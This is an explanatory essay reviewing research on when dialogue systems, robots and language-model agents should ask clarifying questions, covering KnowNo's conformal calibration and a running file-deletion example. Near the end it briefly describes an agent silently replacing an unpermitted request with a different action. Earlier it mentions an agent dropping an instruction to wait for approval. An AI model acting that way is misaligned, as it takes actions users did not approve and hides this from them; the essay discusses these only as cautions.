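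*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) describes several exchanges. In one, a visitor asked to see Fred Smith and added "Can you contact him?", which the recognizer returned as "way you contact in". Although the system had misrecognized a third of the request, it understood it well enough for current purposes and was confident enough about the visitor's goal to say it would call Fred Smith.

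Another visitor mentioned a friend on the third floor and asked whether to call him or have the receptionist get him. This time the speech recognizer's output was garbled, and the most likely goal, asking for directions, had a probability of only about one half. The visitor was clearly looking at the camera, so the system attributed the failure to mishearing. It said that it might not have heard properly and asked the visitor to repeat the request.

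A second system, Presenter, moved through PowerPoint slides on spoken command. When the lecturer turned to face the audience, Presenter could recognize the words, but the camera input suggested they were meant for someone else, so it tended to ignore them. In another example, a user kept correcting Presenter. At first the best response was to ask the user to confirm Presenter's guess. After the third turn, it was better to set the task aside and look for the source of the trouble, or to give up.

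Paek and Horvitz present selected demonstrations and report no trial that compares either system with a simpler one. They also built the initial networks by hand. But the receptionist and the slide presenter used the same components for attention and hearing, and to move to a new task the designers replaced only the module that held the possible goals. Asking for a repeat, confirming a guess and troubleshooting are useful whatever the user wants, so an agent with no list of goals could use them too.

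Findings about the effort these repairs take are harder to apply to language model agents. In the 1999 paper, Paek and Horvitz asked 104 people to imagine a receptionist who hadn't understood them, and to rate different replies. The participants clearly preferred "can you repeat that?" to "I need more information". One explanation Paek and Horvitz offer is that repeating a sentence takes less work than elaborating on it. They also suggest that a system unsure of the meaning might do better to pretend that it had misheard. For an agent that reads typed text, this would be dishonest and also useless, because the user would paste the same sentence again.

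### What to do after failing to understand

Researchers on dialogue systems distinguish a misunderstanding, where the system reaches a wrong interpretation, from a non-understanding, where it reaches none. A system can always detect a non-understanding, so it can try to recover at once. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) studied ten ways of recovering, using RoomLine, a telephone service for booking any of 13 conference rooms. Forty-six people held 449 conversations with it, totaling 8,278 turns.

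The ten strategies included asking the caller to repeat or rephrase, repeating the system's own question, giving examples of what the caller could say, and staying silent. The system could also move on by dropping the question. For example, if it failed to learn whether the caller wanted a small or a large room, it could propose a particular room instead. To compare the strategies fairly, the researchers had the system choose among them at random for one group of callers. Moving on was among the most successful strategies.

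| | All callers | Native speakers of English | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns not understood | 17.0% | 13.4% | 25.2% |
| Turns misunderstood | 13.5% | 9.8% | 22.5% |
| Tasks completed | 75.1% | 85.2% | 44.1% |

Bohus and Rudnicky also sorted the errors by level. Poor speech recognition and badly segmented audio accounted for about 65% of the non-understandings. Most of the others came from requests that the system could not interpret or carry out. RoomLine understood "cancel reservation" and "delete reservation" but not "erase reservation", and it couldn't handle a request for a room on "Monday or Tuesday". A language model would easily understand both requests, but for the second it would still have to search each day separately or use a booking tool that could search both at once.

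People don't seem to recover from errors the way machines usually did. In *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, Skantze paired eight users with eight human operators who guided them around a simulated campus. The operators couldn't hear the users. They read the output of a speech recognizer that got about 42% of the words wrong, with doubtful words shown in paler grey, and replied through a device that distorted their voices. Each pair attempted five routes, and the pairs completed 80% of the 40 routes within ten minutes.

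When operators couldn't make sense of an utterance, they admitted it in only about a third of cases. Otherwise they carried on with the directions or asked a question about the task, such as what the user could see nearby. These questions helped operators better understand what the user said next. Admitting failure left users feeling that they were doing worse. In interviews afterwards, users generally thought that the operators had almost always understood them.

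The operators chose their own strategies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each strategy. They may have admitted failure mainly when the text was hopeless, in which case the next utterance might have gone badly whatever they said. Their success also depended on recognizing when the text was worthless, which they did well enough that they very rarely misunderstood anyone. An agent may lack this skill. If it does, and it carries on without admitting failure, it will do the wrong thing while its user feels understood.

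### How often language models check

Language models nearly always form some interpretation of a request. They can reply fluently to almost any request, so their failures are mostly misunderstandings, which give them no signal that anything is wrong.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) measured how often models use three acts that help people establish understanding: clarification questions, acknowledgements and follow-up questions. They took human conversations involving teaching, emotional support and persuasion, and had models write the next turn at various points. On average, the models' turns were 77.5% less likely to contain one of these acts than the turns people had produced. Training on data about which replies people prefer made the acts rarer. The counts don't show whether a question was needed, and a person comforting a friend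 has more reason to acknowledge what was said than an agent organizing files.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar, Horvitz and colleagues studied real chat logs and found that language models started a clarification a third as often as people did and made follow-up requests a sixteenth as often. Early problems in a conversation predicted later breakdowns. The human comparison came from conversations in which one person helped another book hotels, trains and restaurants. Booking requires asking for missing details, so the task probably explains part of the gap.

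Neither study shows that asking less leads to worse results, but *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. The researchers gave 15 models the same tasks, once as a complete request and once in pieces spread over several turns. Performance fell by 39% on average when the request arrived in pieces. Putting all the pieces into a single message removed most of the loss, so rewording the request into pieces wasn't the main cause. The models tended to fill in missing details with assumptions, attempt a full solution too early and keep relying on that attempt after new information contradicted it.

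The simulated users in the 2025 experiment revealed one piece of information at a time and didn't object when a model made a mistake, though a person might have. Newer models have since replaced all the ones measured here, so the figures may no longer hold. But the models went wrong in the way grounding theory predicts, by treating their own guesses as common ground before the user had accepted them.

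### Which levels remain when the user types

Typing removes most failures of hearing, and most failures of attention on the agent's side, since the harness delivers every message. Speech recognition errors can still occur when users dictate their requests. An agent can also lose words it once had, like the one that summarised its conversation history and dropped the instruction to wait for approval. That agent needed to recheck an old message, which is possible because typed text, unlike speech, remains available.

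A speaker can see a listener look away, but Clark and Brennan note that the sender of an email has no guarantee that anyone will read it soon. An agent likewise can't treat a user's silence as acceptance of its plan, because the user may not have opened it.

Typing also changes how often people check that they understand each other. In speech, a listener can say "okay" without interrupting, but typing it takes effort, and it may arrive at the wrong moment. Brennan observes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people who communicate by email, fax or letter tend to ground larger instalments than people who talk. For an agent, one instalment may be a paragraph of instructions followed by an hour of work, and misreading the first line can affect everything that follows.

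Meaning and intended action are as uncertain in typed messages as in speech. If a user writes "the shared folder is full of old reports", it is unclear what "old" means and whether the user wants the reports deleted, wants advice or is just complaining. The design of older systems often settled what the user wanted, since a person who rang the ticket line wanted a ticket, but a general-purpose agent has to infer it.

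### Showing a plan instead of asking

If a paraphrase is good evidence of understanding, an agent might do better to show the user a draft or a plan than to ask a question. The user can correct whatever is wrong, including mistakes the agent would not have thought to ask about. For example, a user who can't define what makes a file "old" may still notice one that shouldn't be on the agent's list.

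People often work this way themselves. Skantze's operators kept the task moving. In *Miscommunication Recovery in Physically Situated Dialogue*, Marge and Rudnicky asked people online to respond to instructions that were ambiguous or impossible to carry out. When an instruction was impossible, people generally preferred to suggest another plan.

But a plan is easier for the agent to produce than for the user to check. Clark and Brennan separate the effort of producing an utterance from the effort of receiving and understanding it. An agent can list 40 files in seconds, while the user needs several minutes to check them. The user could answer "Do you mean by date, or only reports with a newer version?" in a moment. If Davies is right that people try to limit their own effort, many users will skim the list and approve it, and the agent will then treat the list as settled although nobody has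 examined it.

If the agent waits for the user's approval, the plan is an explicit confirmation with more to read. If the agent goes ahead unless the user objects, the plan is an implicit confirmation, and the earlier inequality applies. Going ahead may be fine for the layout of a document, where one exchange can correct a wrong guess. But the agent should wait before erasing a file that nobody could recover, because no number of exchanges would repair a mistake, so *r* has no upper limit.

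A good plan for the shared folder would state the agent's interpretation first, followed by its riskiest consequence: "I've taken 'old' to mean last edited before 2025. That covers 30 reports, and 12 of them have no other copy. Should I delete them all?" The user can reject the interpretation without opening the list. This works because the agent can produce the list quickly and without changing anything. When a draft would take an hour of coding, asking first is quicker, and the model has no early attempt to keep relying on.

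## Which questions people answer well

Some questions take much more work to answer than others. For example, a user can say what they mean by "old" far faster than they can check a list of 40 files. Researchers who build robots that learn from people have compared such questions by having people answer them.

### Three kinds of question

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) describes three kinds of question a robot can ask while learning a skill. With a label query, the robot performs the skill and asks whether it did so correctly. With a demonstration query, it sets up a situation and asks the person to show it what to do from there. With a feature query, it asks whether some aspect of the task matters.

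| Kind | From a robot learning kitchen skills | From an agent told to delete the old reports |
|---|---|---|
| Label: is this right? | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | "I've listed 30 files. Are they the right ones?" |
| Demonstration: show me another | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | "Could you mark a few reports that you would delete?" |
| Feature: does this matter? | "Can I pour at different heights?" | "Does it matter whether a report has a newer version?" |

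A "yes" to a label query gives the robot another good example, but a "no" is harder to use because it applies to the whole movement and doesn't show which part was wrong. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the robot perform the skill in short segments and ask after each one. An agent could likewise ask about one group of files at a time.

An answer about a feature can cover many cases at once. In *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) give the example of a robot learning to pour water. The robot asks whether height matters at the start of pouring. The person says no, so the robot can propose starting positions far above or below those it has seen and expect the person to accept them. When asked about the end of pouring, the person says height does matter, so the robot tries only end positions close to those it has seen. In the shared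 folder, one answer about newer versions could settle the question for dozens of files.

Feature questions work only if the person can recognize the feature. The 2011 paper says that an inexperienced teacher might not understand "orientation around the y-axis relative to an external coordinate frame", and suggests that the robot move its arm back and forth to demonstrate the feature. An agent can usually describe a property of a file in ordinary words, but it still has to pick a property that the user thinks about.

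### What people ask when they are learning

Cakmak and Thomaz expected that the questions people ask would be easy for people to answer, so they first studied human learners. Twelve people learned four tabletop tasks, such as stacking coloured circles in a pattern loosely based on a sandwich. For each task they watched videos of two demonstrations, asked the experimenter at least three questions, and then did the task themselves. On average, each person asked about 41 questions in 25 minutes.

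Of these questions, 82% were about features, 14% were about whether something was right and 4% were requests for a demonstration. People used most feature questions to test a guess about whether a feature had to have a certain value (35%), mattered at all (28%) or could have a certain value (27%). In the other 10%, they asked openly what values were possible. Of all the questions, 81% called for a yes or no.

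The experiment's design probably raised the share of feature questions. Participants could replay the videos at any time, so they had little reason to ask for another demonstration. The researchers also told them not to ask about the purpose of the tasks, reasoning that nobody could explain it to a robot. A language model agent, however, can use such an explanation. For example, if the user says the shared folder has run out of space, the agent can look for large files as well as old ones.

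### Answering a robot's questions

In a second experiment, 18 people taught three skills to Simon, a humanoid robot with a head, arms and upper body. They moved Simon's arm through each skill twice and then asked whether Simon had any questions. The robot asked two scripted questions about each skill: label queries about pouring cereal, demonstration queries about adding salt and feature queries about pouring soda.

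| | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who thought it the smartest kind | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| People who thought it the easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| People who thought it the most informative for the robot | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Average seconds to ask | 14.1 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Average seconds to answer | 3.3 | 24.1 | 7.2 |

Only the ranking for smartness was statistically significant, so the ten votes for label queries as the easiest are weak evidence, although the answer times are consistent with them. A few people didn't understand a feature query until the experimenter repeated it. Excluding those delays, people took 4.1 seconds on average to answer a feature query, close to the figure for label queries.

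The time it takes to ask a question also matters, because people had to watch Simon perform the whole movement before they could judge it. Label and feature queries each took about 17 seconds to ask and answer. An agent's user has the same burden when they have to read a long list of files before answering.

The experiment can't show which kind of question teaches a robot most, because Simon wasn't running a learning program. Each kind of question also always went with the same skill, so some of the differences may come from the skills. People's votes on smartness reflect the impression a question made. One person, for example, preferred feature queries because they avoided "repeating the whole process of pouring coke".

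The answers also show that yes/no questions can leave out important conditions. Seventeen of the 18 people answered the label queries with a plain yes or no, and 15 did so for the feature queries. One person who had said yes later wrote that the movement "would only work for a full box of cereal". Another couldn't give a yes or no about pouring from different heights because "it depended". Some left out such details because they doubted that the robot would understand them. A language model can understand "yes, except the contracts", but a user who sees only "approve" and "reject" buttons has nowhere to write it.

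A learner can ask more than one kind of question. In *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries*, Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova had a program learn to recognize the items needed to prepare or pack a lunch. With each of five strategies that combined a question about useful features with requests for examples or labels, the program learned more efficiently than it did by asking only for examples or only for labels. The researchers used collections of images instead of live teaching, so their results don't show how people would respond to a learner that switches between kinds of question.

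### Who decides when the robot asks

*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) reports an earlier experiment that varied how often the robot Simon asked questions. Twenty-four people taught Simon concepts made from two paper shapes. A house, for example, was a pink triangle above a square of any colour. The teacher laid out two shapes and either told Simon whether they made a house or tested Simon by asking whether they did.

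The 24 paper shapes allowed 552 arrangements, but an efficient teacher would need only seven. After one example of a house, the teacher only has to show which of six properties matter (the colour, shape and size of each piece), and six more examples, each changing one property, would do that. Yet when Simon asked nothing, only six of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. People in this mode also tended to overestimate how much Simon had learned, which can lead a teacher to stop too soon.

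Simon asked questions in three other modes:

- In one, it asked after every example the teacher labelled.
- In another, it chose its moments. It asked if the last example had taught it nothing, or if more than 80% of the possible examples would teach it nothing.
- In the third, it asked only when the teacher said "Do you have any questions?"

Simon learned more accurately and from fewer examples in all three of these modes than when it asked nothing. The three modes didn't differ significantly. Part of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone taught the silent robot first. People also taught a different concept in each mode, and they found some concepts harder than others.

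Questions didn't save time, however, because teachers now underestimated Simon and went on teaching after it had learned the concept. An agent may have a similar problem if it asks good questions but never tells the user that it has what it needs.

The modes differed more in how they felt to the teacher. When Simon asked after every example, some people felt bombarded or reduced to a minor role, though one found teaching "really easy because I didn't have to think". Teachers rated who was in control on a scale from 1 (completely the teacher) to 7 (completely Simon), and this mode averaged 4.46, significantly higher than any other.

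The researchers then had people choose between the other two asking modes. Two thirds preferred the robot that asked only when invited. The rest preferred the one that decided when to ask, which they found less effort to work with and more balanced. Some people who liked inviting questions admitted that they could forget to, and Simon then behaved much like the silent robot. Relying on invitations is a serious weakness in an agent that can delete files. A user who thinks "old reports" is clear has no reason to invite a question, so the agent has to be able to ask uninvited before it does anything irreversible.

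People didn't always do what Simon asked, and the researchers had told them that they didn't have to. They answered a larger share of the questions when Simon asked constantly than in the other two modes, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected the constant questions to meet the most resistance. This is probably because Simon sometimes asked for an arrangement that it could already classify, and did so more often in the modes with fewer questions. It could ask for only one of the two shapes to change at a time, so it had to request such an arrangement when there was no other way to reach a useful one. Some teachers tested Simon on the arrangement it had requested and found that it could already classify the arrangement correctly.

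When the robot Simon asked questions constantly, people declined a larger share of the ones that would have taught it something. Cakmak and colleagues recommend avoiding uninformative questions because they can weaken a teacher's trust in the useful ones. If an agent asks when a report was last edited, although the folder shows the date, the user may trust its next question less.

### Asking people who have other work to do

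Simon's teachers had come to the laboratory to teach, but people whom a robot questions in an office have other things to do. Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010), in *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, tested CoBot, a robot without arms that guided visitors to meetings. When it was unsure of its position, it asked the visitor to click on a map.

Five visitors each followed CoBot to four meetings, and all answered its questions. Four thought it asked too many, and one thought the number about right. Four said they would use it again because it led them to the right rooms, told them about their hosts and arranged for drinks. The fifth would use it again only if it asked fewer questions. Five people are too few to show how many questions visitors will accept, but their ratings suggest that people may tolerate more questions than they would like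 from a machine they find useful.

CoBot could ask far less often by considering whether the answer would change its next move. It measured how widely its estimates of its position were spread, and whether those estimates called for different moves. In a corridor, it might be uncertain how far it had travelled, but it would carry straight on wherever it was. On a route with 12 meetings, CoBot made 62 requests when it asked on either sign of uncertainty, but only eight when it required both, and none of those eight came in a corridor.

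CoBot finished the route in 1,653 seconds with eight requests for help, compared with 1,692 seconds without any. But the first figure allows eight seconds for each request. If people had taken more than about 13 seconds to respond to each one, CoBot would have finished sooner without asking.

A robot may need someone to press a lift button or make coffee when nobody is nearby. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso argue that the robot should travel to an occupied office to find a helper, and that its planner should weigh the time spent waiting for help against the interruption to people in their offices. In related work with Anind Dey, they found that several people in an office building were willing to help, but that their work schedules limited when they could.

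An agent can message anyone in the company without leaving the folder, so it can easily ask people who gain nothing from the task. The colleague who wrote one of the old reports may be the only person who can say whether that report matters, but unlike CoBot's visitors, the colleague gets no help in return.

### What to put in the question

Someone who hasn't been watching a robot may need more than the question itself to answer well. Cakmak and Thomaz cite work in which Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso tried to make people's answers more accurate by adding context or a statement of the robot's uncertainty to its questions. In two later studies, Rosenthal and her co-authors tested four additions: the robot's surroundings, its best guess, its uncertainty about that guess, and feedback about the sensors behind the guess. In the first, people helped a toy robot recognize the shapes of blocks, and in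 the second they helped a mobile robot work out where it was. The same combination produced the most accurate answers in both studies, and it did better than the one specialists in human-robot interaction had predicted would be best. Bullard and colleagues report that Rosenthal and her co-authors also recommended asking the person which features matter.

The specialists' wrong prediction is a good reason to test the wording of an agent's questions on users. A question with three of the additions might be: "The folder has 40 reports, and 12 of them have newer versions. I think those 12 are the ones you mean, but I'm not sure. Is that right?" "I'm not sure" helps only if the agent uses it when it is more likely to be wrong.

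A suggested answer could also mislead people. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment in which interviewers mentioned objects that had not been in a scene and later asked witnesses about them. Witnesses interviewed this way by a person recalled the scene 40% less accurately than witnesses given no false information. The same script had no effect when a small robot delivered it. A language model agent writes more fluently than that robot spoke, so its users may be less resistant to a wrong guess.

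### Wording a request so that the listener can act on it

When a robot gets stuck, its software may have identified exactly what would help, but the person it asks may not have been watching. Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014), in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, studied this problem with a team of small robots that assembled IKEA tables and failed about once every two minutes. Their program compared the positions of the parts with what the plan required, worked out what a person could do to fix the failure, and then searched for a sentence to request that action.

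The program generated sentences from a small grammar and scored each by the probability that a listener would take the intended action. In simplified form:

P(intended action | sentence) = F(sentence, intended action) / Σ F(sentence, action)

F measures how well the sentence fits an action in the current scene, and the sum covers every action the listener might think the robot wants.

Suppose the robot needs a white table leg that is on a black table, and another white leg is on the floor. "Give me the white leg" fits both actions, with an F of 0.9 for each, so the listener has a 0.9 / 1.8 = 50% chance of choosing correctly. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" might have an F of 0.8 for the intended leg and 0.1 for the other, which raises the chance to 0.8 / 0.9, or about 89%. A program that looked only at how well each sentence fitted the intended action would choose the shorter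 one, because 0.9 is higher than 0.8.

Tellex and colleagues tested the method online. Each participant saw a request and a picture of a scene, then chose which of five videos showed the right response.

| How the robot chose its words | Example | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase | "Help me" | 21% |
| A template | "Please hand me part 2" | 47% |
| The best fit to the intended action | "Give me the white leg" | 52% |
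| The best chance that the listener acts correctly | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 64% |
| The researchers wrote the request | "Take the table leg that is on the table", followed by an instruction to put it in the robot's hand | 94% |

"Help me" was no real improvement on guessing, which would give 20%. The method's requests scored 64%, significantly better than the template's 47% but far below the requests the researchers wrote by hand after testing wordings on online workers. Most failures came from ambiguous phrases. For instance, many people confused a leg "near" the black table with one "under" it.

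Sixteen people then worked on their own assembly task while the robots built tables beside them. When a robot got stuck, half the people heard "Please help me" and the other half heard a specific request. The first group made no error in 57% of its interventions, compared with 78% for the second. The first group solved the problem within a minute in 70% of its interventions, compared with 80% for the second, a difference that could be due to chance. People who heard the general request had time to try several things, so they often solved the problem in the end. An agent's user may not be able to experiment as safely, because a wrong command can destroy the only copy of a file.

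Some people answered the robot with a question of their own, which the robot couldn't handle. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) have since collected 1,893 questions that 100 people would ask a household robot. Language model agents can answer questions like these, so their first request for clarification doesn't have to include every detail.

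The furniture robots' program could calculate its scores because its grammar had few words and the scene had few objects. An agent can't list everything a user might do in response to a message, but it can check how the message would read to someone who hasn't seen its work. For example, "The operation failed with a permissions error. How should I proceed?" leaves the user to find out what went wrong. A better message is "I can't delete three of the reports because Priya owns them. Should I leave them or ask her?", which gives the user two actions to choose from.

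### What a question implies

A clear question can still give a false impression. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, object to dialogue systems that ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity. In their example, a person tells a robot to run over Sean, and the robot asks which Sean. The question implies that the robot is willing to run over one of them, when it may have rules against doing so that it has not yet applied.

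Jackson and Williams tested this objection on 60 people recruited online. The participants read about a robot with "some rudimentary ethical training" and two important laboratory computers. They rated whether it would be permissible for the robot to destroy one of the computers, and whether the robot would think so. One group then imagined ordering the robot to inspect "the computer", and the robot asked whether to inspect the left or the right one. The other group imagined ordering the robot to destroy it, and the robot asked which one to destroy. Everyone then gave both ratings again.

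After the question about destruction, people were more inclined to think that the robot would consider destruction permissible, and to consider it permissible themselves. Jackson and Williams report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 9,400 times as likely if the type of question affected people's view of the robot as if it didn't. For people's own view of whether destruction was permissible, the factor was about 107. Bayes factors measure the strength of evidence, and even a small effect can be supported by strong evidence.

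The participants only read a short text, with no robot present, and it's unclear what they inferred. Jackson and Williams suggest that some may have supposed the robot knew the computers weren't really important, which would be a reasonable conclusion from its question.

Alternatives proposed for later study include refusals, rebukes and questions such as "Do you really want me to destroy a computer?". For an agent, the order of the checks matters as much as the wording. Suppose a user asks it to erase "the audit files", but the folder contains two sets and the company has to keep both. If the agent asks which set to erase, the user will expect it to erase one. The agent should first check whether it may erase either.

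Questions can also make a machine look more capable than it is. *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) describes a robot that asked a simple question when it was unsure which object a person wanted. Participants thought it understood phrases such as "on the left" and that it might be following their gaze, but it could do neither. The participants had received no specific instructions on how to operate the robot, according to MIT Technology Review's *This Robot Knows When It's Confused and Asks for Help*. Similarly, a user who gets a sensible question about old reports may assume the agent has read them all, when it has looked only at their names and dates.

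The wording of a yes/no question can show which answer the asker expects. Cakmak and Thomaz noticed that their human learners added "right?" when they strongly expected a yes. One person said "I can use either hand, right?" after starting to move. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that robots could word questions this way to show how confident they are. An agent that writes "You don't need these, right?" should therefore have good evidence that the user doesn't need them.

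### From a robot in the room to a message on a screen

Most of these experiments took place face to face, and people relied on this when asking questions. In the study of human learners, 62% of questions involved pointing, holding something up or acting something out (74% in tasks about movements and 46% in tasks about goals). An agent can similarly show the user two of the reports and ask which one counts as old.

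A robot that stops and waits is also harder to ignore than a message, especially with an experimenter in the room. Recent studies of programming assistants by Pu and colleagues and by Kuo and colleagues match the older findings on compliance and control. People often ignored what the assistants offered, and Pu's programmers found it less disruptive to start the exchange themselves, much as most of Simon's teachers preferred to invite its questions. Neither study tests the findings on kinds of question, because both assistants mainly made suggestions.

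Simon's teachers also had an advantage over many users because they knew exactly what counted as a house before they started. An undecided user has no such standard to answer from, even when asked only whether a feature matters. *Asking the Right Question* studied a robot that led discussions in which people came up with ideas as they talked. Prompts for new ideas were associated with a wider range of ideas, and prompts to elaborate with longer and more developed discussion. Prompts to take another perspective seemed more useful once people already had ideas to evaluate. No strategy was best throughout. With an undecided user, an agent might do better to begin by asking what they still use the folder for, and to ask about particular reports once they have something to judge them by.

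## Turning open-ended plans into a short list of options

An agent can ask whether "old" refers to age or version only if it has considered both meanings. The ticket line took its possible meanings from a schema written by a designer. A language model can instead write out some possible plans for each request when it arrives. Since 2023, researchers have used such lists to decide when a machine should ask and what it should ask about.

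### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a planner for robots called KnowNo. It ran on PaLM-2L, a Google language model that much stronger models have since replaced, but the method works with any model that reveals the probability of each possible next word. For each step of a task, KnowNo does the following:

1. The model receives a list of the objects in view, the person's instruction and a few examples from other scenes. It writes four different possible next steps.
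2. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the five under the letters A to E.
3. The program shows the model all five and asks which is correct. It reads off the probability of each letter as the model's next word and uses these probabilities as scores.
4. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks the person to choose from those that remain. A person who chooses "not listed" tells the robot what to do instead.

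A model can also assign a probability to a whole sentence, but longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities regardless of meaning. Ren and colleagues tried scoring sentences on requests with vague numbers, such as "put some blocks in the green bowl". The robot asked for help in every trial, even after they corrected for length. When the model instead scored the letters that labelled the options, the robot asked in 79% of trials.

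### Where the threshold comes from

An option with a score of 0.8 isn't necessarily right 80% of the time, so KnowNo sets its threshold by conformal prediction. This statistical method uses any score to build a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It needs calibration cases, which are example situations where someone has marked the right option.

Suppose there are 400 calibration cases, and the designer accepts that the set will leave out the right option in 15% of new cases. The program first calculates how far the model's score for the right option fell short of 1 in each case:

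κ = 1 − score of the right option

It sorts the 400 values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

⌈(400 + 1) × (1 − 0.15)⌉ = ⌈340.85⌉ = 341

where the brackets mean rounding up. If this value is q, the threshold is 1 − q. Since the largest shortfalls belong to the lowest scores, the threshold is simply the 60th lowest score that the model gave to a right option.

If a new case comes from the same source as the other 400, its shortfall is equally likely to fall in any of 401 positions in the sorted list. The right option stays in the set if the shortfall falls in one of the first 341 positions, which has a probability of 341/401, or just over 85%. This holds whether or not the model's scores are accurate. If the scores are poor, the threshold is lower, so more options remain and the robot asks more often.

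The 85% is an average over the samples of 400 cases that the researchers might have drawn, and an unlucky sample could produce a threshold that is too high. Ren and colleagues wanted to be 99% sure that their own sample was good enough. Under their formula, a designer who wants 85% has to calibrate for errors in about 11% of cases, which lowers the threshold from the 60th lowest score to the 44th lowest.

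In the researchers' main example, a person tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. Suppose the threshold is 0.12 and the model gives these scores:

| Option | "Place the bowl in the microwave" | "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.35 | 0.03 |
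| Pick up the plastic bowl | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Pick up the metal bowl | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.06 | 0.02 |

After the vague instruction, two options reach the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl to use. After the precise one, only the plastic bowl remains, so the robot goes ahead. But if the model had done better on the calibration cases and the threshold were 0.40, the robot would also have acted on the vague instruction. Whether the robot asks therefore depends on the calibration cases as well as the request.

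### What happened on real robots

In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to what a simulated person liked. The researchers set the error allowance at 25% and ran 50 trials with KnowNo.

| Method | Task success | Trials with help | Steps with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 92% | 58% |
| Keep the top options until their scores add up to a set total | 72% | 100% | 72% |
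| Always take the top option | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Help nearly doubled the success rate, but the robot needed it in almost every trial. The task made this likely, because the researchers told the model only ten of the person's 28 likes and dislikes. If three foods were chosen at random, the model would have been told about all three only around 4% of the time. The experiment shows that the robot made good use of help, but it doesn't show how often the robot would need help in a home where most instructions are clear.

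A second robot worked in an office kitchen, with an error allowance of 15% and both clear and ambiguous instructions. It asked for help in 67% of trials and succeeded in 76%, compared with 51% without help. KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of the kitchen trials. Many of the failures therefore happened while the robot was carrying out a correct plan.

The researchers also ran the kitchen planner, without the robot, on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that tended to pick the letters D and E over A and B. The share of correct plans stayed at 87% because the person answering the questions made up for the weaker model, but the share of cases that needed help rose to 86%.

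### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if new requests come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Ren and colleagues ensured this by generating both from the same descriptions of scenes and instructions. An agent may be asked to tidy a folder and then to repair a program, by a user whose habits differ from those of the people who supplied the calibration cases. A company could collect 400 requests about its own shared folders, and labelling them might not take long, since the researchers labelled 400 single-step cases in about an hour and a half. But the company would need new cases whenever the requests changed, and would have to recalibrate whenever it changed the model.

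KnowNo also assumes that the person always answers truthfully and correctly, that the model's text input describes every relevant object, and that the robot can carry out any step it selects. Earlier experiments on robots' questions give reason to doubt the first assumption, since people left out conditions or ignored questions.

Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers the average over all requests and counts every error equally. A planner with a 15% allowance could be right about nearly every request to move a file and wrong about most requests to delete one. A smaller allowance also requires more labeled cases. With 400 cases, the allowance can't go below 1 in 401, because the formula would then require a 401st value, which doesn't exist. An allowance of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 labeled cases.

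Long tasks are also difficult for KnowNo, which calibrates on whole tasks using the lowest score that the right option received at any step. This suits a robot that sorts three toys, but a coding agent may take hundreds of steps. If the right option scores below 0.10 at one step in 100, and the steps are independent, about 63% of 100-step tasks will include at least one such step. A threshold that keeps the right option at every step in 85% of tasks must then be well below 0.10, so the agent will also keep many wrong options and ask constantly.

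### Removing options that can't be carried out

A robot should not ask which of two bowls to microwave if one would damage the microwave. *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment of Large Language Model Planners* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) addresses this by multiplying each option's score by an estimate of whether the action is possible and safe. One version of the estimate is 1 if every object named in the option is in the scene, and 0 otherwise. Another is the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether the action is "possible and safe".

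In the bowl example, suppose the plastic bowl gets an estimate of 0.95 and the metal bowl 0.05. Their scores become 0.46 × 0.95 = 0.44 and 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.02. Only the plastic bowl now reaches the threshold of 0.12, so the robot doesn't ask.

Mullen and Manocha tested this on KnowNo's kitchen tasks with GPT-4 and a wheeled robot with no arm, so a person picked up each object for it. At a 70% success rate, their robot needed help in 42% of cases, compared with 63% for KnowNo's scores. They compared the methods across a range of thresholds without calibrating a specific threshold, so these figures lack KnowNo's guarantee. A designer could restore the guarantee by running KnowNo's calibration on the new scores.

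An agent should be careful about removing options without telling the user. If a user asks it to erase the audit files and it lacks permission, it may score that interpretation of the request near zero and carry out a different one. It should instead tell the user that it can't erase the files.

### Choosing a question by information gain

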